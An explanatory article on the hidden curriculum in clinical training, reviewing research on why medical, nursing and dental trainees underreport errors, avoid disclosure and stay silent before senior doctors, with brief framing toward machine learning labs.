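# The Hidden Curriculum and Safety Teaching in Clinical Training, and What It Suggests for Machine Learning Labs

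## What is the hidden curriculum in clinical training?

The hidden curriculum is what students learn from an institution's structure and culture, rather than from the lessons its teachers plan and announce. The term comes from research on American elementary schools in the 1960s. Since the 1990s, writers on medical education have used it to explain why formal courses can have so little effect on how doctors behave. The idea applies naturally to patient safety, because medical, nursing and pharmacy schools tell students to report errors, admit them to patients and challenge unsafe decisions, but those students then work beside people who may do none of this. Students of machine learning also learn much of their trade inside working research groups, so the idea may be useful there too.

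A case from an American delivery room shows how practice can differ from what students are taught. Joshua Liao was a medical student when a resident, a qualified doctor still training in a specialty, asked him to remove a placenta after a moderately complicated birth. He did not know how but was afraid to say so. He tried anyway and tore the umbilical cord, and the bleeding that followed forced the senior doctor in charge to step in. *Speaking up about the dangers of the hidden curriculum* (Liao, Thomas and Bell, 2014) uses the story to show how hierarchy keeps people quiet about hazards. In Varela's retelling in *The hidden curriculum* (2015), the resident was reprimanded and Liao had to leave the room. He spent about two more weeks in obstetrics and never heard anyone mention what had happened.

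Nobody in that room told Liao to hide his ignorance, and any safety course would have told him to ask for help. On the ward he met a hurried team, a superior who assumed he could do the job, and then silence. His memory of one birth cannot show how often this happens, but Liao and his co-authors thought such subtle pressures were far more common than open bullying, and perhaps as harmful. Munyikwa, in *Vulnerability as strength*, recognised the account from her own medical school. In the small-group sessions of her patient safety course, her classmates asked how to get round hierarchy and avoid retaliation. Their teachers had recommended open and honest communication, which she thought assumed an ideal team.

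The mismatch extends well beyond safety. *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism* (Lehmann, 2018) is a position paper from the American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine. It noted that more than half of medical students had experienced a disconnect between what their schools explicitly taught and how they saw faculty behave, according to *Navigating the hidden curriculum in medical school*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

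### From the classroom to the ward

American medical students generally spend their first two years mostly in classrooms, studying basic science and practising clinical skills, sometimes on actors who play patients. *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in "On Doctoring" Courses* (Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell, 2015) describes a course at Dartmouth's medical school that covers interviewing, physical examination and clinical reasoning over those two years. From about the third year, students rotate through hospital departments on placements. After graduating with a medical degree, they become residents, who treat patients under supervision while they continue training. A fully qualified senior doctor, called an attending in the United States and a consultant in Britain, is responsible for the patient and the trainees. Nursing and pharmacy students also go on placements, often under a preceptor,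 an experienced practitioner who oversees their daily work.

Residents are in an awkward position in this hierarchy because they supervise students and answer to the senior doctor. In Liao's case, the resident delegated the task and was then blamed by a superior. Hafferty and his co-authors describe students as living in great fear of offending faculty, and think the fear reasonable, since the same faculty assess their competence and professionalism. Those assessments can contribute to the dean's letter, a reference from the medical school that may decide where a graduate gets a residency. Safety researchers call this kind of difference in power an authority gradient when it makes it hard for the junior person to question the senior one.

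Nobody runs the whole of a student's education. *Educating for the oath* (2021), a medical student's article on KevinMD, points out that students divide their time between the university that grants the degree and the hospital that hosts the placement. The person who writes the safety syllabus may therefore have little say over the ward where students are supposed to apply it. Gofton and Regehr (2006), in *What We Don’t Know We Are Teaching*, a paper addressed to orthopaedic surgeons, observe that for a student, a direct supervisor and a few senior trainees represent the institution's values.

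### What safety courses ask of trainees

Formal safety courses teach trainees to file incident reports, which the hospital keeps so that others can learn from errors and near misses. A near miss, or close call, is an error that could have hurt a patient but did not. Trainees are also taught to tell the patient or family when an error has occurred, which is called disclosure, and to speak up, which means voicing a concern at the time to someone who can still act on it. Courses also ask them to look for causes in systems as well as individuals. For example, when a nurse gives the wrong drug, similar packaging or a short-staffed shift may be part of the explanation. *Improving patient safety by enhancing raising concerns at medical school* (Johnson, Malik and colleagues, 2018), a study from University College London, treats raising concerns as a professional responsibility of both students and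 doctors.

Whether a trainee can do these things depends a good deal on the workplace, and the field has separate names for the conditions that help. Safety culture is the broadest term and covers a workplace's shared beliefs and habits about risk, error and blame. A just culture is a policy under which managers do not punish honest error but still hold people to account for recklessness. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will be humiliated or punished for raising a question, a concern or a mistake. A hospital could have a good just-culture policy and still have a delivery room where a student would be afraid to say "I have never done this."

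Students notice the difference between their course and their placements. *Preregistration nursing students' perceived confidence in learning about patient safety* surveyed students at selected Kenyan universities. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that their training had taught them how reports of harm and near misses can lead to improvements, and 65% agreed that their programme covered the "system" side of safety well. Only 46.3% agreed that different preceptors, who supervise students at work, dealt with safety issues consistently. This was the lowest figure among the seven statements about how their education handled safety. The survey recorded students' impressions and did not measure whether anyone's behaviour changed.

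Some schools, though, have no strong formal safety lesson for the ward to undo. *Undergraduate medical students' perceptions and intentions regarding patient safety during clinical clerkship* cites a survey of 125 medical schools in one high-income country, of which only 10% had safety content in their elective or required courses. Where schools teach so little about safety, a trainee who fails to report an error may never have learned to. The same paper gives hand-washing as an example of a lesson that needs both the classroom and the ward. Lecturers tell students to wash their hands before tending to each patient, but students will truly learn it only if residents and faculty do it in front of them. Teaching by visible example is called role modelling, and it is positive when the example fits the formal lesson and negative when it contradicts it.

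### From Jackson's classrooms to Hafferty's medical school

Philip Jackson, an education researcher at the University of Chicago, introduced the phrase "hidden curriculum" in *Life in Classrooms* (1968). He studied young children and argued that pupils have to master the unwritten expectations of school as well as its lessons. In *The Daily Grind*, a chapter from a later printing of the book, Jackson (1974) begins with the fact that a child who has attended kindergarten and the elementary grades regularly will have spent a little more than 7,000 hours in classrooms by junior high school. Most of those hours are filled with routine so familiar that parents, teachers and children hardly notice it. A child asked about the day will mention a test score or a new classmate, but not the waiting and lining up.

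Jackson grouped what children must learn to cope with in school under crowds, praise and power. His account of praise bears most directly on medical error. He noticed that teachers seldom lose their temper over a misspelled word but do scold children for arriving late, making noise or pushing in line, so pupils soon learn that teachers judge their conduct as well as their schoolwork. Pupils also learn how the reward system operates, and they publicise good evaluations and hide bad ones, for example by losing a poor report card on the way home. Most also disguise their failures to comply, at least sometimes. Jackson saw no deep difference between copying a test answer, feigning interest in a discussion and falsely claiming to have finished homework, since pupils do each to avoid censure or win unearned praise. He concluded that getting on in school partly means "learning how to falsify our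 behavior."

The parallel with a trainee who keeps quiet about a mistake is perhaps too easy to draw, because Jackson emphasised that children have to be in school, whereas medical students compete to get in. But in a hospital placement, as in the classroom he described, a person with power watches and grades how someone behaves, and medical students have more to lose from a bad grade than a seven-year-old does.

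The sociologist Frederic Hafferty brought the idea into medicine. *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* (Hafferty and Franks, 1994) responded to calls from doctors and the public for more ethics teaching in medical schools. Many people in medicine thought such teaching could convey information about ethics, such as how to recognise a common problem or reason about it, but could not decisively influence a student's personality or guarantee good conduct.

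Hafferty and Franks challenged this belief. They argued that medical education as a whole is moral training that shapes the sort of doctor a student becomes, and that formal ethics teaching is one small part of it. Most of the critical influences on a doctor's identity, they said, lie outside the official courses, in a hidden curriculum. On this view, the sceptics had underrated how much training changes people, and the reformers had relied too much on official courses to change them. Hafferty and Franks did not measure these influences. They recommended that schools design ethics courses with the surrounding culture in mind and make them a seamless part of training, rather than abandon them.

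If the same argument applies to safety, another lecture on disclosure adds only a little to a large body of experience, and its effect will depend on the rest of that experience. School leaders seem to have had more faith in formal teaching than this would justify. Gofton and Regehr cite a study in which 82% of medical school administrators named role models as a main influence on students' professional standards, but 66% also named coursework and 59% named first-year orientation.

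### Three curricula, and where to look for them

Four years later, Hafferty (1998), in *Beyond curriculum reform*, brought the idea closer to a method. He observed that reformers had spent much of the century rewriting the medical curriculum without fundamentally changing how students trained. He proposed that they treat the medical school as a "learning environment" and ask what students learn instead of what teachers teach. This differed from the approach of the body that accredits American medical schools, which for most of the twentieth century had concentrated almost entirely on official statements of course content, hours and requirements. A school could satisfy that body by showing that its students had spent enough hours on subjects such as anatomy.

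Hafferty divided the environment into three parts. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* (West and Shanafelt, 2007) reproduces his wording. The formal curriculum is "the stated, intended, and formally offered and endorsed curriculum". It includes, for example, a lecture on how to file an incident report and the exam question that follows it.

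The informal curriculum is "unscripted, predominantly ad hoc, and highly interpersonal" teaching and learning between faculty and students. Hafferty and his co-authors later gave the example of a workaround, where the rules prescribe one way to transport a patient or perform a procedure and a colleague explains that everyone there does it another way. Informal teaching is not always bad. It also includes a resident stopping in the corridor to show a student how to check a drug dose.

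By the hidden curriculum, Hafferty meant influences that work through an institution's "organizational structure and culture". If a school schedules its safety sessions wherever they won't interfere with the science courses, and drops them once placements begin, students may well conclude that safety is a minor subject, even though no teacher has said so. Hafferty and his co-authors also distinguish a null curriculum, which is what students infer from omission. For example, they might infer that something doesn't matter if nobody mentions it in class or attends to it on the ward. The two weeks of silence after the torn cord would be an example of the null curriculum.

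People often conflate the informal and hidden curricula, and some researchers doubt that the larger concept is precise enough to be useful. Hafferty distinguishes the two by whether people are aware of the lesson. Everybody on a ward knows about the workaround, so it is informal. Hidden lessons are part of routines that people take for granted, and newcomers are most likely to notice them. A student on a first placement notices the oddities, then gradually stops as the place becomes normal. In the AAMC article, Hafferty offers a simpler comparison between the posted speed limit and the speed people can drive without getting a ticket. This conveys the general idea well, but by his stricter definition it describes an informal rule, since every driver knows both speeds.

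The hidden curriculum can also be beneficial. *The Positive Influence of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Meyer, Archer and Smit, 2025) reviewed 23 publications that described good effects. For example, students learned compassion from the doctors around them and gained confidence in teams that welcomed their contributions. The structure of a job can also teach good lessons. Residents taking over a group of patients normally work from a written summary left by the previous resident. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, introduced a "warm handoff". David Stern, a doctor there, says this structural change teaches residents about teamwork and personal connection with patients, which he finds hard to teach in a classroom.

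Hafferty told educators to look for an institution's hidden curriculum in its policies, its evaluation of students and staff, its allocation of resources, and its slang. Someone applying this list to Liao's delivery room would ask whether the department required a discussion after an unexpected bleed, and whether a student who admitted that he had never removed a placenta would get a lower grade for it. They would also check whether anyone on the shift had paid time to discuss the incident, and listen for what the residents called students who asked too many questions.

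## What do trainees learn on the wards about reporting and admitting errors?

A safety course would have told the staff in Liao's delivery room to file an incident report after the umbilical cord tore and to disclose the error to the mother. A resident might do only one of these, apologising to a patient without filing a report, or filing a report but letting the family think the complication was bad luck. Researchers mostly study reporting and disclosure separately, and nearly all of their evidence comes from surveys in which trainees describe their own behaviour.

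### Seeing an error and reporting it

*Patient safety attitudes and behaviors of graduating medical students* (Wetzel, Dow and Mazmanian, 2012) surveyed 139 fourth-year students at Virginia Commonwealth University, 96% of the class of 2010, about their attitudes to patient safety and their own behaviour. Most recognised errors and held the attitudes that a safety course tries to instil, but they rarely reported the errors. The researchers attributed this partly to the authority gradient.

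Almost the whole class answered the survey, so the result can't come from a few disaffected students. The true rate of reporting may have been even lower, because people tend to overstate their own good behaviour. The survey shows a gap between attitudes and behaviour, but it can't show that the wards had undone what a formal course had taught, because these students had only had informal discussions of patient safety.

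In *Enculturation of unsafe attitudes and behaviors*, Bowman, Neeman and Sehgal (2013) asked fourth-year medical students in San Francisco about the safety culture of the places where they had trained. They adapted a questionnaire that a US government agency had designed for hospital staff. The students generally thought well of the teamwork and felt that they had enough supervision, but they were uncomfortable reporting errors and worried that people would hold errors against them.

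"Enculturation" in the paper's title means absorbing a group's culture. The students may well have done this, but a survey of senior students cannot establish it without data on how the same people felt when they arrived. Some may have feared blame since school, as Jackson's account of children hiding bad report cards suggests.

Dental students are an interesting comparison because they treat patients themselves from early in training, so more of the errors they see are their own. *Incident and Adverse-Event Reporting in Undergraduate Dental Education* (Padmanabhan, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies from 11 countries and found that underreporting was common. In the starkest example, a Turkish survey of 323 dentistry and dental-assisting students, 42.4% had witnessed a medical error and 3.4% had reported one. The gap probably exaggerates the problem a little, since several students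 may watch the same error, and each might reasonably expect the supervising dentist to report it. But few of these students seem to have known much about the notification system.

Students in these studies were least likely to report events that they thought minor. In Pakistan, dental students were fairly confident about reporting errors in general but less consistent about reporting errors that had harmed nobody. This is unfortunate because near misses let a hospital or clinic learn with the least harm. In an Iranian study, dental students often failed to report their own cuts and needle injuries, and a common reason was that the injury seemed insignificant. These students were injured themselves, so fear of blame for hurting a patient can't be the only reason trainees stay silent, and some just don't see the point of filling in the form.

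Padmanabhan and colleagues did not grade the quality of the 13 studies, which were mostly small and relied heavily on what students said about themselves. Few of the studies described a formal test of whether students could report an incident properly, so a dental school can graduate students without knowing whether they have this skill.

### Trainees who never learned how

A student who files no error reports may have learned that reporting is unwise, or may not know where to find the form. If nobody has shown students how to report, the gap is in the formal curriculum, and a good practical session might fill it.

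In Britain, this gap seems to have been much of the problem. Ashcroft, Bradley and colleagues (about 2009), in *Patient safety in health care professional educational curricula*, studied eight university courses, two each in medicine, nursing, pharmacy and physiotherapy. They read course documents, interviewed course leaders and health service managers, and observed teaching and placements. They also held 38 focus groups with 162 people, including students, newly qualified staff and patients. Course leaders took national safety policy seriously, but safety was mostly implicit in what they taught, and incident reporting hardly featured. A later summary of the same project by Crowe, Cresswell and colleagues (2011), in *The case study approach*, reported that, on the whole, students had no exposure to or involvement in incident reporting schemes.

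This study examined what eight courses contained, so it can't be used to estimate a national rate. It is still strong evidence on this point, because the researchers compared documents, observation and the accounts of several groups rather than relying on students' memories alone. They also found that university teaching encouraged openness less reliably than is usually assumed. Tutors demonstrated ideal practice and warned students about the consequences of falling short, often a complaint. In a second-year medical class, a researcher heard a teacher warn that a patient might take something the wrong way, and then "they've got a complaint against you". There, the formal curriculum itself presented error as a danger to the student. Tutors seldom discussed how good practice breaks down under pressure.

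At one Greek medical school, students in their clinical years rated their knowledge of how to report an error about as low as preclinical students did, which suggests that they learned little about it on the wards. *Patient Safety ‘Through Undergraduate Medical Students' Eyes’* (Pappa, Xymitidis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, where three mostly preclinical years come before three years of hospital rotations. The survey went to every medical student and got 638 replies, a response rate of 32%. Students rated their own knowledge from 1 to 5. On how to report an error, the preclinical students averaged 1.8 and the clinical students 1.9, a difference that could easily be chance. On ways of speaking up about an error, both groups averaged 2.4.

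The clinical students did rate themselves slightly higher on the types of human error and the factors that contribute to them. Time in hospital seems to have taught them something about errors, but not what to do when one happens. They also rated their education in quality and safety lower than preclinical students did (4.1 out of 10, compared with 6.6), perhaps because they had found out what it left out.

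The Greek survey contains little sign that the wards had taught students to favour concealment. Preclinical and clinical students agreed about equally that openness about mistakes would be acceptable where they worked (3.5 and 3.4) and that filling in reporting forms would help improve safety (3.7 and 3.8). If hospital training were steadily wearing down students' belief in openness, the two groups would probably differ more clearly. Still, about half of the whole sample (51.2%) feared a culture of blame.

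This finding is tentative, partly because two-thirds of the students did not reply. Only 26 of those who did were in their sixth and final year, so a change that comes late in training might not show up. Pappa and her colleagues also compared different students at one time rather than following the same students through the course. Greek medical schools do not teach patient safety systematically, so there was little formal teaching for ward experience to contradict.

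American graduates were not much better prepared when they started their first jobs. *A Culture of Safety From Day 1* (Eliasz, Kalet and colleagues, 2018) described a simulation course for 145 new interns (first-year residents) at NYU Langone. The interns came from 56 medical schools, so no single school's culture could explain the results. While 61% said they had witnessed a medical error as students, only 35% had received any formal training in patient safety. Before the course, 56% felt comfortable speaking to a supervisor and just 27% felt comfortable reporting an error.

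The course put groups of interns through a four-hour simulation of a first night on call, with actors as patients and nurses, so the researchers could watch behaviour as well as ask about it. In one task, a blood culture bottle had the wrong label. Somebody noticed in 70% of the groups, but only 33% of all groups told the nurse who was helping with the blood draw, so more than half of the groups that noticed the mistake did not tell the nurse. Speaking up is different from filing a report, but the pattern is the same as in Wetzel's survey, where students recognised errors and then did nothing visible about them.

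Afterwards, more than 94% of the interns said they were more comfortable reporting an error. The increase may have been very small, and people who have just enjoyed a course tend to rate it generously. Still, if four hours of practice made nearly everyone more comfortable, inexperience was probably part of the reason for their discomfort. A deeply learned rule against reporting would presumably take longer to unlearn. The team planned to check later whether the course affected the number of incident reports, which would be a much better test.

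### Trainees who learn not to report

Other trainees have watched qualified staff hide errors. In *Exploring Nursing Students' Perspectives on Patient Safety Culture in Clinical Settings*, Bartoníčková, Kohanová and colleagues (2025) surveyed 482 Czech nursing students from 16 faculties in 2021, and later interviewed 12 third-year students at one faculty. The survey asked about 13 aspects of safety culture on placements. Teamwork within units scored highest, with 70.4% positive answers. The lowest scores were for how often staff reported events (37.0%) and whether they responded to errors without punishing people (42.4%). Bowman and her colleagues had found much the same combination in San Francisco, in a different profession and health system.

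The interviews suggest some reasons for the low scores. One student, whom the researchers call Nora, recalled that after an event the nurse "just waved her hand over it". Another, Olivia, said that most adverse events stayed hidden because some nurses did not want to report them and get into trouble. A third, Andrea, said that nurses who made a medication error would ask a doctor whether it was serious, but she had never seen anybody write one down.

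Andrea's account is perhaps the most revealing, because the nurses she watched were careful about the patient. They checked whether the error had done harm and got a doctor's opinion. A student working beside them would learn the sensible-looking rule that an error matters if it turns out to be serious. But the hospital wants the report for the sake of the next patient, and the rule doesn't account for that. The rule also fits the dental studies, in which students passed over events that seemed minor.

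The twelve interviews show that the two explanations for not reporting can overlap. They can't show how common any of this is, especially since the researchers chose only students who had been involved in or seen an adverse event. One student, Michael, worried about having an event documented because he knew that the head nurse would take it up and there would be trouble. He also said that he had never taken part in a report and did not know how to record an event. In the survey, 40% of students were unaware of the reporting system. A student who spends months on a ward without seeing a report filed isn't shown how to file one, and may also conclude that nobody there thinks it worth doing. Hafferty's null curriculum, the lesson that students infer from an omission, covers both the missing instruction and that conclusion.

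Some British students in the eight-course study had taken in the message about blame more directly. A final-year medical student complained of a "criminalisation of making errors" and said people would not want to report an error if they thought it would end their careers. Students also knew that their placement mentors could fail them on safety, and mentors had to protect patients while teaching. Both pressures made it hard to talk frankly about how care goes wrong.

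What happens after an error presumably also affects whether a trainee reports the next one. *Housestaff and medical student attitudes toward medical errors and adverse events*, a survey of residents and students at an academic medical centre, had a rather low response rate, but its results fit the Czech interviews. Trainees understood why safety measures mattered, saw significant barriers to reporting, and did not describe positive learning experiences when errors occurred. By contrast, at an American dental school cited by Padmanabhan and colleagues, third-year students presented 279 adverse events they had met in the clinic so that they could reflect on and learn from them.

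### When a regulator stopped promising anonymity

If fear of consequences keeps trainees from reporting, they should report less when they lose their anonymity. Something like this happened in Britain in 2014, though not as a clean experiment. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, surveys more than 50,000 doctors in postgraduate training every year, and in 2012 it began asking specifically whether they had concerns about patient safety where they worked. In its *National training survey 2013* (2013), 2,746 trainees, or 5.2%, raised an unresolved concern. In its *National training survey 2014* (2014), the figure was 404, or 0.8%.

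These concerns differ from incident reports because trainees were telling an outside body about their workplace. They often described an ongoing problem, such as too few staff, and seldom admitted a mistake. Of the trainees with unresolved concerns in 2013, 68.6% had already reported them elsewhere, mostly to their employers.

The regulator had changed three things at once. It told trainees to take concerns to their own hospital first, asked them to describe specific incidents rather than make general complaints about the service, and warned them that it could not guarantee their anonymity in this part of the survey because an investigation might need their help. Cooper (2014) emphasised the loss of anonymity in *Junior doctors still lack the confidence to whistle-blow*, a report in the *Independent*, but acknowledged that the new survey methods might account for part of the fall.

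They might account for much of it. In 2013, 61.4% of concerns were about a lack of staff or resources, and many of these were probably general complaints of the kind the new guidance discouraged. Local training bodies estimated that they had already known about 80% of the issues raised that year. A trainee who read the 2014 instructions carefully might well have decided there was nothing to add, without being afraid to report.

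Two other figures fit this explanation less well. The share of trainees who said a concern had been dealt with locally fell from 11.1% to 9.6%, when it should have risen if trainees had simply taken their concerns to their hospitals. And judging by the 2014 percentages, around 900 trainees still had an unresolved concern, but only 404 described one. Some of the rest may have had nothing specific enough to write down, and others may have stopped when they read the warning. When the regulator asked trainees for feedback, it found that the prospect of losing complete anonymity had put some of them off in certain circumstances.

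The loss of anonymity probably silenced some doctors, but nobody can say how many, so the fall from 5.2% to 0.8% is not a sound measure of fear. One trainee in Cooper's article explained the fear, saying that getting on the wrong side of a consultant could have "a big impact on your future career". The trainee was talking about reporting bullying, but the consultant would have the same power over references and jobs if a trainee raised a safety concern.

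The 2013 survey also found that junior trainees were much more likely to raise concerns than senior ones. Among doctors in their first year after medical school, 8.7% raised a concern, compared with 2.8% of those in the eighth year of specialty training. The rate was 7.0% among trainees working outside their main specialty and 2.9% among those working within it. The regulator connected these findings with a remark by Robert Francis, the lawyer who had led a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal, that doctors in training were "not likely to be immediately infected by any unhealthy local culture". The pattern also fits Hafferty's view that newcomers notice what everyone else has come to take for granted.

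Differences in their work may also explain why senior trainees reported fewer concerns. The most junior doctors do much of the routine ward work, so they feel staff shortages most, while a doctor in the eighth year of specialty training may have the standing to get a problem fixed without telling a regulator. The survey compared people at different stages in different jobs, so it cannot show whether senior trainees had grown used to bad practice or had less of it to complain about.

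### Telling the patient

*The attitudes and experiences of trainees regarding disclosing medical errors to patients* (White, Gallagher and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2003 survey of students, interns and residents at two American academic health centres. Of the 1,138 people surveyed, 889 (78%) replied. Almost all of them (99%) agreed that doctors should tell patients about serious errors, but 87% acknowledged at least one possible barrier. The most common barrier, at 59%, was that the patient would not understand, and 42% thought that the patient might not want to know. Only 33% mentioned the risk of a lawsuit.

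Among the residents, 83 (45%) had been involved in a serious error and 62 (34%) had disclosed one. More than half had no serious error of their own to disclose, so the second figure does not mean that two-thirds kept quiet. Even if all 62 were among the 83, at least 21 residents had been involved in a serious error and never disclosed one, though some of their patients may have heard about it from the senior doctor. More residents (63%) had disclosed a minor error.

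As with incident reports, many trainees had never been taught how to disclose an error. Only 33% of the whole sample had received any training in this, and 92% said they would like some, particularly at the time they had to disclose an error. These figures are more than twenty years old, and the share with training may have changed a good deal since.

*How trainees would disclose medical errors* (2011), a later survey by White's group, asked trainees how they would handle a specific error, since it is easy to agree with a principle. Each of 488 students and 270 residents in internal medicine read one of two scenarios in which an error had harmed a patient. The patient would probably notice the error in one scenario and probably not in the other. Overall, 43% of trainees said they would definitely disclose the error, 47% said they probably would, 9% said they would only if the patient asked,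 and 1% said they definitely would not.

When the patient was likely to notice the error, 55% of trainees said they would definitely disclose it, compared with 30% when it was hidden. A patient has as much right to know about a hidden error as an obvious one, and arguably more need to be told. The most likely explanation is that some trainees considered whether the patient would find out anyway. These were written answers, given with no angry relative in the room and no senior doctor to consult, so the real rates are probably lower.

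Trainees also differed in how plainly they disclosed errors. Half chose to say outright that an error had happened, rather than describe only a bad outcome. For the apology, 46% chose an explicit one and 52% chose a general expression of regret, such as a doctor might offer for any disappointing result. A patient who heard only about a bad outcome and the doctor's regret could leave without realising that anyone had made an error.

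In a survey comparing students with residents, more senior trainees were less likely to apologise explicitly. This fits the idea of a hidden curriculum, in which residents pick up guarded language from the senior doctors they work with. But the survey did not follow anyone over time. Residents also have more responsibility for patients than students do, and that alone may make them take the possibility of a lawsuit more seriously.

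Trainees who had received disclosure training were more willing to disclose errors. Their odds of giving a more willing answer were 40% higher than those of trainees without the training (odds ratio 1.40). The training was not randomly assigned, so trainees who already cared about honesty with patients may have been more likely to seek it out.

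## Why do trainees stay silent in front of senior doctors?

Trainees can file an incident report in private, hours after an error, but they often have to speak up in front of the person who is making the mistake. If that person is the senior doctor, he or she probably knows more than the trainee and may also write the trainee's assessment. This authority gradient can make trainees afraid to object and less sure that anything is wrong.

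### What a trainee weighs up

Some trainees stay silent because they don't notice that anything is wrong. In the NYU Langone simulation, 30% of the groups of interns missed the mislabelled bottle. Trainees who do notice something odd must decide whether it is an error. A surgeon who departs from the textbook may be making a mistake, or may have a good reason that a student hasn't learned yet, and the student often can't tell which.

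*Facing hierarchy* describes how residents coped with a simulated obstetric case in which the supervising doctor backed a wrong decision. All of them felt the hierarchy, even though the supervisor was played by a more senior resident they knew. One explained that supervisors "have the clinical experience behind them" and expected to act much the same in a real case. Another had not challenged the decision because the supervisor was a member of staff and "I'm in a training program".

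The first resident deferred to the supervisor's knowledge, and the second to the supervisor's rank. These two kinds of deference would look the same on a ward, but they probably feel quite different. A trainee who assumes that the senior doctor knows best may not feel afraid or even hesitant, so a survey about fear would miss this kind of silence. Such deference is often sensible, since the more experienced person is usually right.

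Trainees who are fairly sure of a problem still have to find a way to raise it. For *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), Sur, Schindler and colleagues interviewed 18 surgical residents about what they did when a supervisor's clinical decision worried them. The residents felt torn between leaving the final decision to the supervisor and protecting the patient. Whether they spoke depended on how approachable the supervisor was, the department's culture, their own knowledge, the strength of the evidence and the risk of harm.

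Most of these residents raised their concern as a question, though some stated it directly. For example, a resident who thinks a surgeon is about to cut in the wrong place might ask how surgeons choose the spot. This lets the surgeon correct a mistake without embarrassment, and a resident who turns out to be wrong has only asked for some teaching. But the surgeon may assume the resident just wants to learn, answer the question and carry on. Sur and colleagues found that residents had no consistent method for raising a concern and thought they needed training in it.

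Many trainees also have a grade to protect. Farlie, Coventry and colleagues (2025), in *We might be put into situations we are uncomfortable with*, interviewed 36 students in Australia and New Zealand about questioning low-value care, meaning care that does the patient little or no good or is more likely to harm than help. The students came from professions such as pharmacy, nursing and radiography, but not medicine. They emphasised that they needed to feel safe before starting such a conversation. A supervisor who took offence could mark them down or give them fewer chances to learn.

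In earlier research by Sevenhuysen, a member of the same team, educators who supervise students admitted that such conversations could feel confronting. But many also remembered changing their practice because of a student's question, so students who keep quiet because they expect to be ignored may be too pessimistic. The interviews with students are better evidence of why some keep quiet than of how many do, because the students had volunteered and Farlie's team acknowledged assuming that students were unlikely to speak up.

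### One surgeon with two scripts

Interviews can't show that a senior doctor's manner causes the silence, because timid trainees may say little to anybody and may also remember their supervisors as more forbidding than they were. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, avoided this problem by randomising how a surgeon treated each student.

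Fifty-five medical students took two personality tests and then practised on a simulator for laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, where the researchers taught them to burn tissue before cutting it. Burning seals the blood vessels, so cutting first risks making the patient bleed.

The researchers then randomly assigned 28 students to an "encouraged" group and 27 to a "discouraged" group. Each student assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. With the encouraged group, the surgeon followed a script with lines such as "Your opinion is important." With the discouraged group, the lines were more like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon otherwise conducted the operation in the same way.

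During the operation, the surgeon told the student to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned this instruction and did not cut.

In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001), but with so few students the true gap could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percentage points. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or stage of training.

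The trial is strong evidence that a senior doctor's words can silence a trainee who knows better. Every student had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so a lack of teaching can't explain the gap between the groups. A few remarks seem to have changed whether about half of the students objected. Still, eight students objected after the surgeon told them to save their questions, and five did not object after he asked for their opinion.

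Barzallo Salazar and colleagues concluded that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less often. But perhaps students are normally quiet and the encouragement made them bolder. We can't tell from the trial, because no group worked with a surgeon who behaved as usual. If most trainees speak up unless someone puts them off, a hospital may only need to deal with its rudest surgeons. But if most are silent by default, even polite surgeons need to invite objections.

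One simulated operation also can't show how often trainees stay silent in real ones. The students knew that no patient would bleed, which may have made it easier to go along with the surgeon. Their careers apparently didn't depend on the surgeon's opinion, which may have made it easier to object. The mistake was unusually clear because it broke a rule they had just practised, while real errors are often much more ambiguous. "Save questions for next time" is also an order, so some of the discouraged students may simply have obeyed it.

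The acting also matters. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing doctors were supposed to seem authoritative but tended to seem dismissive. The staff running the sessions wondered whether students would have resisted less if the doctor had been more forceful. The figures of 82% and 30% presumably depend on the surgeon's performance too, so they shouldn't be treated as rates for hospitals in general.

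### The same mistake by a nurse and a senior doctor

A survey can cover far more trainees than a simulation, and a careful survey can separate how serious a mistake is from the rank of the person making it. William Martinez, a doctor at Vanderbilt University, and his colleagues surveyed interns and residents at six American medical centres in 2013 and 2014. They received 837 replies, a response rate of 47%. *To err is human. To speak up?*, an article by Murphy for the American Medical Association, describes the two imaginary situations the researchers used.

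The trainees rated how likely they would be to speak up in two situations. In one, a clinician breaks sterile technique while placing a central catheter, a tube that goes into a large vein. In the other, a clinician is distracted by text messages on a ward round. The trainees rated each situation with the clinician as a nurse, an intern, a resident and an attending. The danger to the patient stayed the same, so any difference in the ratings should come from the clinician's role.

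About nine in ten trainees would probably speak up to a nurse, intern or resident who broke sterile technique, but only 64% would do so to an attending. Trainees probably expected an attending to take the correction badly, or to have more power to make them regret it. Martinez told Murphy that both power and the response trainees anticipated affected whether they felt comfortable speaking up. Trust in the attending's judgement probably explains little of the drop, because there is no good reason to touch something unsterile and then handle the catheter, as there might be for an unusual incision.

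Trainees found the texting doctor much harder to challenge, and only 9% would probably speak up if the doctor was an attending. Martinez suggested that people see a slip in sterile technique as an accident but texting on a round as a deliberate act that reflects on the person's character, so a comment about it feels more like an accusation. The gap can't be explained only by trainees thinking that texting was harmless, because among those who saw a high risk of harm in both situations, 71% would challenge an attending over the catheter and 20% over the phone. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review that cites these two figures, concludes that trainees' silence depends on the context and the type of threat and is not their default.

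The trainees' accounts of their own recent behaviour fit that conclusion. About half had seen a breach of patient safety during their latest month on the wards, and 71% of those had raised it with the person involved. Of the trainees who had seen unprofessional behaviour, such as someone insulting a colleague or covering up an error, 46% had raised it. The most common barrier to speaking up about a safety breach was the worry that it would get someone else in trouble, which 46% of all the trainees chose, while 42% chose fear of conflict or anger. Some trainees may therefore stay silent out of a kind of loyalty.

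These findings come from trainees' own reports, and fewer than half of those invited replied. Each trainee also rated all four ranks, so the purpose of the question would have been fairly obvious. Some may have exaggerated the differences between ranks, and others may have hidden them to look fair.

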